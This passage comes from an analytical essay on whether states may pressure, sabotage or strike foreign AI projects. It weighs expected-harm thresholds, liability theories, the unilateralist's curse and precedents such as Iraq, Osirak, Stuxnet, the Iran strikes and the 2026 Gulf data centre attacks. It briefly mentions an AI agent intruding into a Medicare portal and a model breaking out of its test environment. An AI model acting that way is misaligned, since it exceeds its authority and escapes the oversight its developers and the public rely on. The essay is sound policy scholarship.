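Van Benthem assumes for the sake of argument that sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace. Under the Tallinn Manual, a state can violate that rule by infringing another state's territorial integrity or by interfering with its inherently governmental functions. Neither test, as worded, mentions intent. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility also contain no general requirement of intent, so whether it is required depends on the particular obligation. The rule of non-intervention is different because it requires coercion, which is hard to commit unintentionally.

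If the agent in the Medicare portal had belonged to the US Department of Defense, the intrusion would have been an act of the United States, even with the same data and damage. Governments that treat any unauthorised access by a foreign state as a violation of sovereignty could then have called it unlawful. Other governments would first ask whether the agent had caused a loss of function or interfered with the work of government, and reading health statistics probably did neither.

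*Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) notes that states have often defended themselves by saying that they made a mistake or hit the wrong target. It argues that this defence will probably work less well for AI, because it can be impossible to establish what anyone intended when an opaque system acts alone. If violating sovereignty required intent, a government could protect itself by using agents it does not understand. But holding states responsible for every stray connection would turn trivial errors into international disputes. A test of reasonable care would avoid both results, though states have not agreed on one.

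### Market rules as outside action

The Commission's inquiries target two companies, and the AI Act applies to models sold in Europe. On a narrow view, this is ordinary domestic regulation, like a safety standard for imported cars. But to keep selling in Europe, OpenAI might have to change how it isolates and monitors experiments in California, a matter that American law leaves largely to the company.

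The inquiries count only loosely as outside action against the United States, because the Commission can get what it wants without a change in American policy. But if the United States has chosen to leave such testing to the companies, a European order would partly undo that choice. Bloomberg reports that the investigations could increase tensions with Washington, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

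The EU has a good answer to that accusation if it applies the same rules to everyone. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said the EU had also sent requests to several Chinese companies, according to the Bulgarian report *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*, published by Таралеж. National control also gives Europeans the right to decide what they buy. An American company that finds the conditions too intrusive can leave the market, though leaving would be expensive for a large developer.

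## Whether a risk is enough, and who may judge it

As far as is known, the AI incidents of 2026 did little damage abroad. People who want outsiders to stop an AI project usually fear a much worse disaster that has not happened, and experts disagree about how likely it is. Outsiders who wait for proof may act too late, but if they act on a forecast, they may kill people to prevent a disaster that was never coming.

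### The expected-harm test

One way to decide is to compare the deaths that outside action would prevent with the deaths it would cause. Let p be the probability that a project causes a disaster, and H the number of people the disaster would kill. Let e be the share of the risk that the action would remove, and C the number of deaths the action would cause on average. The action prevents p × e × H deaths on average, so it saves more lives than it costs only if

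p > C / (eH)

In an invented example, a disaster would kill 10 million people and an air strike would halve the chance of it. The strike would kill 5,000 people directly and carry a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 1 million, which adds 10,000 deaths on average. C is 15,000 and eH is 5 million, so the strike passes if the chance of disaster is above 0.3 per cent. If the chance of war is 10 per cent instead, C rises to 105,000 and the threshold to 2.1 per cent.

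Other assumptions move the threshold much further. In every row below, the strike kills 5,000 people directly.

| Deaths in the disaster | Share of risk removed | Risk of war | Chance of disaster needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 50% | 1% chance of 1 million deaths | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 50% | 10% chance of 1 million deaths | 2.1% |
| 10 million | 5% | 10% chance of 1 million deaths | 21% |
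| 10 million | 50% | 10% chance of 100 million deaths | No chance is high enough |
| 8 billion | 50% | 10% chance of 1 million deaths | 0.003% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 10% chance of 100 million deaths | 0.25% |

If the disaster would kill everyone, the test permits a strike even when the disaster is very unlikely and the strike carries a serious risk of nuclear war. Some people take this as a reason to act. Others take it as a reason to distrust the test, since anyone who can tell a story about extinction could use the test to justify a bombing.

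The share of risk that an attack would remove is probably the hardest number to estimate. The developer can rebuild, and another company may train a similar model a year later. If the attack pushes the project into secrecy and haste, it could raise the risk, and then the attack would not be justified at any value of p.

The formula tests only proportionality. Under Taylor's necessity test, a state would also have to consider milder options, including waiting for better evidence. Buchanan and Keohane (2004) point out in *The Preventive Use of Force* that Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but that averting the threat by then required greater sacrifices.

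Some scholars would let calculations of this kind decide when states may use force. Posner and Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, model the decision to attack a "rogue" state and argue that the law of self-defence should sometimes cover threats that are not imminent. Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Preventive War, What Is It Good For?*, argues that consequences can justify preventive war in a few exceptional cases, though he thinks the Iraq war was wrong. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles also count a small chance of a disaster as a risk, but they impose duties of care on the host state and give outsiders no right to attack.

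### What the target has done

The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that passing such a test does not make an attack just. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, he starts with an argument for early action. All defence is preventive in a sense, because nobody can defend against harm already suffered. An attack in progress may fail, while a planned one may be almost certain to succeed. He imagines a patient who will be paralysed in a week and whose enemy has written down a detailed plan to kill him then. The police don't believe the patient. McMahan thinks the patient may kill the enemy first if he has no other way to survive.

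He then imagines a five-year-old with a rare combination of genes that gives its carriers a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming serial killers, whatever treatment they get. Locking the child up for life might be permissible, as a kind of quarantine. But unlike action against the enemy with the plan, it would still wrong him, because he has done nothing to lose his right to freedom. Society would owe him as normal and happy a life as it could arrange.

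The probability of murder could be the same in both cases, so probability can't explain the difference. McMahan explains it by liability, the idea behind Taylor's sliding scale. The enemy has done something that makes him liable to defensive harm, and the child has not. By the same reasoning, McMahan holds that a state is liable to preventive attack if it has committed an offence that could itself be a just cause for war and that makes a future unjust attack more likely. The offence may be too small to justify a war alone, but it may justify one together with the future threat. He leaves open whether a weaker connection could be enough.

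A company that trains a model lawfully, for sale, looks more like the child than the enemy. Its government has no plan to attack anyone. If the government skipped a safety assessment that it owed its neighbours, it committed a wrong that increased the danger, but hardly anyone would call a missing assessment a cause for war. On McMahan's view, this wrong could support pressure or perhaps limited interference, but it would not make the guards and technicians in the data centre liable to be killed.

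The quarantine case gives some support to people who fear AI. McMahan accepts that a grave enough danger can override the rights of people who have done nothing wrong, though he requires very strong evidence. Disabling computers also wrongs people much less than killing them does. Outsiders who relied on this reasoning would have to treat the host country as innocent and pay for what they destroyed. None of the sabotage plans published since 2025 makes this a central feature.

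### A rule that other states could use too

David Luban, a philosopher and law professor at Georgetown University, objects to the test for a different reason. In *Preventive War* (2004), he rejects the argument that preventive war always violates a state's rights, and asks instead what would happen if every state adopted a rule permitting it. India and Pakistan could attack each other, as could many other pairs of rivals. Their leaders would have to estimate distant threats, and people are rarely rational about such high stakes. The rule would also make each rival more dangerous to the other, since each would know that the other was allowed to strike first.

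In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, Shue (2005) develops this last point from the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. If states generally don't strike first, a government can usually wait safely, which makes it safer for its rival to wait too. Announcing a policy of striking first makes waiting more dangerous for both. Shue makes an exception for terrorists who want to kill regardless of what their victims do, because threats can't make them any more hostile. A government in an AI race reacts to threats, so his worry applies to it fully, even if the AI system it builds might be indifferent to them.

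Luban still allows a narrow kind of preventive war against states that are arming with aggressive intentions. He looks for an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, militarism, and growing military strength. He excludes economic threats because, he argues, counting them would have let Japan justify Pearl Harbor. A heavy emitter of greenhouse gases isn't a legitimate target either, however many people its emissions kill.

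Luban also warns about how people calculate probability. He is willing to call an attack imminent if it is, for example, 80 per cent likely, even if it is some way off. But a rival with a 10 per cent chance of attacking each year has an 80 per cent chance of attacking at least once in a little over 15 years, and nobody would ordinarily describe that rival as about to attack. That 80 per cent mostly reflects the possibility that something will change over those years. Luban therefore wants to know the facts behind the estimate, such as the rival's history and present intentions.

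Forecasts of AI catastrophe are often totals of this kind, covering decades and every developer. They also often concern accidents, which Luban's exception does not cover. The exception also allows only the threatened state to act. Luban thought Iraqi weapons would have threatened Iran or perhaps Israel, so even if the weapons had existed, the United States would have had no right to invade. This limit does little to restrict action against a danger to all of humanity, because every state could claim to be threatened.

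### How far the estimates differ

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked more than 2,700 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but well over a third gave at least 10 per cent.

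These forecasts predate today's AI agents, and some of the forecasters have probably changed their minds, but there is little sign that the disagreement has ended. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that experts working on an international AI safety report disagreed about the likelihood of extreme risks. In July 2026 Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said science could not guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. His statement would be true whether the risk were 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent.

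Governments also disagree about the risk. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a June 2026 workshop, reports that many middle powers and emerging economies see large-scale dangers such as rogue AI agents as remote, or as less urgent than their dependence on foreign suppliers. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main concern abroad was that Washington had a "kill switch". If these governments had to vote on stopping a project, many would want to know who would control AI afterwards.

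With a threshold of 2.1 per cent, someone who accepts the specialists' 3 per cent would permit the strike in the example, and someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would forbid it. But neither figure should go straight into the formula, because both cover all AI development over many decades, whereas a strike stops one project. If a 5 per cent risk were spread evenly over a hundred large training runs, each run would carry a risk of about 0.05 per cent. For a disaster that kills everyone, that risk is far above the threshold if the strike risks a war with 1 million deaths, and well below it if the war would kill 100 million.

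So the test can't settle whether to attack a particular project, but it is more useful for choosing between kinds of action. Requesting an inspection or refusing to sell chips kills few people or none, and can be worth doing even on a risk estimate that most experts think is too high. Anything that risks war between nuclear powers needs evidence about the project itself, such as evidence that the model has already broken out of its test environment and its developer carried on anyway.

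### Ten states judging alone

Even if each state judges carefully, the chance of a mistaken attack grows with the number of states that could carry one out. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, any of twenty advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, so the outcome for everyone depends on the most optimistic estimate.

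If each of N states has an independent chance q of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − q)^N, even if none of them is selfish or reckless. If q is 5 per cent, that chance is about 40 per cent with ten states and about 64 per cent with twenty.

In practice, states share intelligence and read the same newspapers, so their judgments aren't independent and their mistakes tend to coincide. This lowers the chance that at least one of them errs, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

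Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. States could share and discuss their evidence before anyone acts, but they may still disagree, and the evidence may be dangerous to share. For example, a government that shows its rivals how it knows a model is close to superintelligence might also show them how to build one. A state could instead correct its own judgment by assuming that it is the one most in favour of acting and that all the others have considered acting and declined. In a simple version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, four states that reason this way should each act only if the benefit looks at least one standard deviation above zero, whereas a state deciding alone would act on any apparent benefit.

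The unilateralist's curse applies to the developer's country too. If nine governments think a training run is too dangerous but the tenth, where the developer is based, permits it, the run goes ahead on the most favourable estimate of the risk. People who cite the curse as an argument against sabotage should therefore accept that it also supports limits on dangerous projects.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that history does not support the case against acting alone, and quotes the original paper as conceding this. Many good things began with someone who ignored the majority. The objection has force for publishing an unpopular idea, which others can examine and reject, but much less for bombing a data centre, which can't be undone.

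### Iraq in 2003

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, arguing mainly that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. He had used chemical weapons, had attacked Iran and Kuwait, and had obstructed inspectors in the 1990s. Even governments that opposed the war suspected that he still had some weapons.

Much of the evidence was poor. American analysts said Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Claims about mobile biological laboratories came largely from an Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made them up. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of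 a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors wanted more months to work, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

The governments that invaded found no stockpiles. They had greatly overestimated p and had also underestimated C, since the war and the violence after it killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Waiting for the inspectors would have done little harm by comparison, and Iraq could not have built a nuclear weapon in the meantime.

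Strict criteria for who may be a target help only if the facts about the target are right. McMahan thinks that if Iraq had really had banned weapons, it might have been liable to preventive action, because having them would have broken the ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War. But he says there was no good reason to believe it had them. Luban uses Saddam's Iraq as a clear example of a rogue state, so his criteria would have let Iran or Israel consider an attack over weapons that did not exist.

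States could make similar mistakes about AI. Saddam Hussein had reasons to keep Iran guessing about his weapons, and AI companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate what their next model will do. A foreign intelligence service could mistake a company's claims to investors for evidence of superintelligence. Inspectors would also have a harder task than in Iraq, where they knew to look for recognizable equipment such as centrifuges.

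*The Future of Preemption*, published in The American Interest in 2005, predicted that after Iraq it would be nearly impossible to win agreement in America, let alone abroad, for another preventive war. Agreement was hard to get, but Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 without Security Council approval. Governments that remember a past mistake may still act alone, which is why many people want a separate body to judge the risk before any government acts.

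### The Security Council and its veto

The Security Council already has the authority to judge whether a risk justifies outside action, but each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues describe the veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because a single member can wrongly block an action, just as a single state can wrongly take one. If each permanent member had an independent 5 per cent chance of blocking a justified action, the action would be blocked about 23 per cent of the time. In practice, members also veto out of self-interest. The Soviet Union blocked new UN members, the United States has blocked criticism of Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria.

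The veto is especially awkward for AI because the United States and China can each block any measure against themselves. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The Council could therefore act mainly against countries that build very little frontier AI.

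The political scientist Inis Claude, whom Buchanan and Keohane quote in a note, compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit. He thought it was safer for the Council to be unable to act when great powers are in sharp conflict. This is a good defence of the veto when the question is war. The expected harm from a strike on a nuclear power is so great that the strike would fail most versions of the test anyway. But the veto can also block inspections and trade restrictions, which lead to far fewer deaths and could be sensible on much weaker evidence.

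### Treaty bodies and coalitions

A treaty body can separate finding the facts from deciding how to respond, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did in Iraq. Its inspectors had access to the sites but no army, and their judgment was better than that of the governments that invaded, but they could not make those governments accept it. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also provides for technical staff, but its Article XII lets a member act first and face review later, so the draft does little to stop a member from attacking because of a mistake.

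A coalition can act without the Council, and requiring several states to agree reduces the curse. Suppose again that ten states each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring an attack. The chance that three or more do so is only about 1 per cent. If the danger is real and each state has a 60 per cent chance of recognising it, at least three will do so about 99 per cent of the time. With the same 60 per cent chance each, all five permanent members of the Council would agree only about 8 per cent of the time. A quorum of three makes both errors unlikely, which neither unilateral action nor a veto does.

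These figures depend on each state judging for itself. Dozens of governments publicly supported the Iraq invasion, but most relied on what the United States told them, and some wanted its goodwill. If a coalition recruits only governments already convinced of the danger, adding members does not strengthen the evidence. A better arrangement would fix the membership in advance, include some states friendly to the target state, and give every member the raw evidence.

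Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, argue that AI systems able to forecast far ahead should be allowed to authorise force against distant threats, which they concede is generally not lawful now. The target would have no way to check such a forecast. If the supposed threat is itself an AI system that people can't reliably predict or control, it is odd to let another AI system decide whether to attack it.

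### Holding both sides to account

Buchanan and Keohane, a philosopher and a political scientist, designed their scheme to make both intervening and refusing to intervene more costly for states that are wrong. It would work as follows:

1. States that want to use preventive force sign a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. They present their evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body assess them afterwards.
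3. After the action, this body checks whether their claims were accurate and whether they used proportionate force.
4. If the findings go against the interveners, they face penalties. If the findings support them, the states that opposed the action face penalties instead.
5. If the Council blocks the action, its supporters can take their case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own checks before and after.

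The notes to their article cover some obvious ways to cheat. A powerful state might promise compensation and refuse to pay, so it could be required to put assets in escrow first, as the United States and Iran did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. A permanent member might veto a report on its own war, so the Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the report as procedural, and so not subject to veto. An occupying power that loses the review would also lose much of its control over the occupied country.

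If this scheme had existed in 2003, the United States would have had to stake money on its claims about Iraqi weapons, and it might have been more willing to wait for the inspectors. The scheme would work less well for AI. Inspectors could search Iraq after the invasion and establish that there were no stockpiles. If a strike destroys a half-trained model, inspectors can check what hardware was in the building and what the developer had planned, but nobody can find out whether the finished model would have been dangerous. Luban makes the same point about preventive wars in general. The penalties would also fail if a state wrongly blocked action against a project that then caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to impose them.

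The coalition of democracies would be hard to defend as a judge of AI. It would leave out China and probably include the United States, whose companies compete with China's. An American complaint about a Chinese project would then go to a group that America belongs to and China doesn't. A mixed group chosen for technical skill would be more credible, though harder to assemble.

Better institutions would not settle McMahan's question. In his *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, he agrees with most of Doyle's proposals for new laws and institutions on preventive war but says they largely overlook a moral constraint. If that constraint is liability, as it is in his account, a fair panel can reduce attacks based on false evidence, but its approval does not make the people being bombed liable to attack.

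### The UN scientific panel

The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members from 37 countries who serve three-year terms. It published its first findings on 1 July 2026. A UN press release (2026) called them the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities and risks. The panel's *Preliminary Report* says that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

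The panel could help fill this gap by giving countries a shared source for judging American or Chinese claims themselves. Most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel's findings could also affect what a government is expected to have known. Maria Ressa, its other co-chair, said the world "can no longer say we did not know", and a state harmed by AI could quote the report to a host state that had ignored it.

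But the panel includes a finding only if scientists broadly agree on it, according to The National. This rule makes the panel's statements hard to dismiss, but it also excludes much of what people dispute, including the chance of catastrophe. The panel could publish the range of estimates and explain why they differ, which would at least make it harder for a government to present one extreme as the scientific view.

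Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes that the panel's role is scientific and not regulatory. A general finding that advanced AI could escape control would not establish whether a particular company's next model will. To find out, someone would have to examine the model and the developer's records, with the host state's consent or under a treaty. The panel reports once a year, and its next annual report is due to inform a meeting in New York in May 2027. But it also plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, so it could respond to a serious incident sooner. Its most practical contribution might be to agree on which tests count as evidence of a dangerous ability, before any government has a particular rival's project in mind.

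## Whether outside pressure and force have worked

The expected-harm test depends on how much of the danger outside action would remove. No government has openly attacked another country's AI project for being unsafe, so most of the evidence comes from other technologies. States have bombed nuclear sites to delay weapons programmes and used trade to influence other countries' rules on ozone, forest fires and air safety.

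### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq, before it began operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. Twelve days later, all 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487* (1981), which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

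The resolution recognises every state's "inalienable sovereign right" to set up technological and nuclear programmes for peaceful purposes. This supports national control, provided the programmes are consistent with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Iraq appeared to meet that condition. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had testified that its inspections there were satisfactory. The Council held that Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no penalty on Israel. That November, the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 36/27* noted that Israel was refusing to comply with the Council's resolution.

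In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), the political scientist Dan Reiter doubts that the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb. The reactor was a poor source of plutonium. The CIA thought it could produce about 1 kilogram a year and Israel thought it could produce 8, while even the most sophisticated small bomb needs about 5. To get enough for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without the French technicians noticing. France could also have stopped supplying fuel.

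After the attack on Osirak, Saddam Hussein brought back a leading physicist he had imprisoned and told him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack triggered a new covert weapons programme but also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years after the attack, Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon.

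Reiter thinks the best defence of the attack is Jeremy Tamsett's. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor made Iraq switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that inspectors would probably have blocked the plutonium route anyway, while nobody was inspecting the secret enrichment work. Neither can show what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked. In 1975 Saddam had publicly called buying the reactor a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, so he might have started a secret programme later even without the attack. But it took the Gulf War and the inspections that followed to end Iraq's programme.

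Like the Osirak reactor, a large AI data centre is easy to find and expensive to replace. Bombing one would likewise leave the engineers with their knowledge and give them a new motive for secrecy. Unlike a reactor, a half-trained model can survive the attack if its developer keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere.

### Sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks that states made on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to delay weapons programmes. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks delayed programmes less, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were.

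The peacetime result rests on very few cases. In a later article, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Both target countries had concentrated their nuclear facilities in one place and depended on foreign suppliers. After the 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme, and that refusal may have mattered as much as the bombing. States also tend to attack only rivals they have already fought, so these cases may reveal little about countries that have not fought each other in recent decades, such as the United States and China.

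Kreps and Fuhrmann also note that the successful attacks came well before a nuclear threat was imminent, when international law gives them the least support. AI training poses the same problem, because stopping a run before the model exists would be most effective, but at that point a worried state has almost no legal right to use force.

In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country with little nuclear equipment may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster and may conclude that it needs a bomb to deter the next attack. She calls this a plausible hypothesis. If it holds for AI, force would work best against countries that import their chips and have few experts, and worst against the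 United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place.

### Sabotage and war in Iran

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, is the closest precedent for the covert sabotage that some deterrence proposals expect. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it, though neither has admitted doing so. The worm changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until they broke, while operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the worm destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months, and its output of enriched uranium rose in 2010.

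Stuxnet also infected tens of thousands of computers outside Iran, although it was designed to damage only one kind of equipment. The Tallinn Manual reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force, but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. Similar sabotage of an AI project might also delay it by only months.

Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June by striking the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear programme. A leaked early US intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed it by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was up to two years. Iran's foreign minister said in November that the country had stopped enriching uranium because its plants had been attacked. The strikes therefore did considerable damage to the known sites.

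The strikes also made the programme harder to monitor. Before them, the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In November 2026, its inspectors still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the highly enriched uranium could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. In June 2026, Grossi said there was a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

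Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports that the IAEA planned to inspect it, but the bombing began on the day of the planned visit. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps warned that Iran's dispersed and possibly hidden facilities would limit what an attack could achieve.

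Diplomacy did not restore the inspections. In late August 2025, France, Germany and Britain started the process of restoring UN sanctions. Grossi and Iran agreed on new inspection procedures on 9 September, but the sanctions returned later that month, and Iran cancelled the agreement in November. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States again went to war with Iran and hit its nuclear sites. Most of the fighting ended in April without a nuclear agreement. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but no other site, and the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

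This means that the governments that attacked know less about the uranium than inspectors knew before, though it doesn't prove that Iran is building a bomb. Iran also argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Both rounds of military action followed IAEA findings. This is a serious problem for AI plans that combine inspection with threats of force, because inspectors who find a dangerous data centre also tell potential attackers where it is.

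Governments disagreed about whether the 2025 strikes were legal. Israel and the United States claimed self-defence, and the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. French President Emmanuel Macron said the American strikes had no legal basis, though he shared their aim. The BRICS leaders called the strikes a violation of international law. In his November 2026 report to the IAEA's board, as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, Grossi wrote that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the principles of the UN Charter.

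The Security Council adopted no resolution condemning the 2025 strikes on Iran, though it had unanimously condemned the 1981 strike on Iraq. This difference does not show that the law has changed, because the United States took part in the 2025 attack and could veto any resolution. The day before that attack, the IAEA's board had also found Iran in breach of its inspection duties, which made Iran's legal position weaker than Iraq's had been.

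### The Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the new war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data centre, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

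Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted Amazon for supporting the US military, so the strikes were not an attempt to prevent harm from AI. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* finds no public evidence that any armed forces used these particular buildings. If no armed forces were using them or about to, the buildings were civilian and the strikes violated the law of armed conflict.

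Neither the UAE nor Bahrain had started the war, though both host American forces. Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported outages, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*. StatusGator's *AWS Middle East data center strikes* counted 92 cloud services that reported disruptions, including those of American companies such as Slack and Snowflake. StatusGator sells outage monitoring, and its count includes services that only slowed for a while and some whose customers temporarily could not reach older files. The Associated Press, in WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), described the disruption as localised and limited compared with earlier Amazon software failures that spread around the world.

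The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. On 30 April, 37 Amazon services in the UAE were still disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three UAE zones, as Haranas reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still access. An AI developer with backups and spare chips elsewhere could also resume work, so an attack that ruined a building might only interrupt the project.

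AI data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that the Indiana site Amazon runs for Anthropic draws an estimated 751 megawatts. But a site in Indiana or central China is much harder to reach than the Gulf sites, which were within range of cheap Iranian drones. The attacks have already affected building plans. Iran threatened the UAE's planned Stargate campus, a huge AI data centre project, but did not strike it. BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* reports that the UAE is now considering spreading the project across the country and putting parts of it underground. Iraq likewise dispersed and disguised its nuclear facilities after 1981. If AI developers do the same, their sites will be harder to attack or inspect.

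### Trade limits in the ozone treaty

The most successful use of trade pressure may be the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. They also banned imports of non-members' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country could avoid these limits without joining if it showed that it met the treaty's standards, so the pressure depended on what the country did rather than on whether it joined.

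By 2009 every UN member state had joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it originally set out to control. South Korea had been expanding its own production, but joined in 1992 when it risked losing export markets for its manufactured goods. China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply, and large chemical companies had begun to develop substitutes, which made switching cheaper. It is therefore difficult to say how much the treaty's limits on trade with non-members achieved alone.

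AI resembles the ozone case in that a few suppliers control a vital input. But refrigerators still work with a different chemical, while no obvious substitute offers the commercial and military advantages of the most capable AI. The United States led the campaign for the ozone treaty but has rejected global governance of AI, and it is the country that most needs to join any AI treaty.

### Singapore's haze law and Europe's emissions rule

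Smoke from Indonesian forest and peat fires regularly drifts over Singapore. In 2014, Singapore passed a law that makes companies liable for fires abroad that pollute its air, with fines of up to S$100,000 a day and S$2 million in total. After severe haze in 2015, it sent legal notices to six Indonesian companies. Indonesia objected when Singapore tried to question a director of one of them. Ten years after the law passed, Singapore had not successfully prosecuted anyone under it, largely because the evidence and the suspects were in Indonesia.

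The law did create some commercial pressure. After Asia Pulp & Paper received a notice, a large Singaporean supermarket chain stopped selling the company's products. Indonesia also ratified a regional haze treaty in September 2014, weeks after Singapore's parliament passed the law and 12 years after the treaty was signed. Given the timing, the law may have influenced the ratification, but Indonesia also had its own reasons to act. The World Bank estimated that the 2015 fires cost Indonesia $16 billion. Indonesia set up a peatland restoration agency in January 2016, but severe haze returned in 2019.

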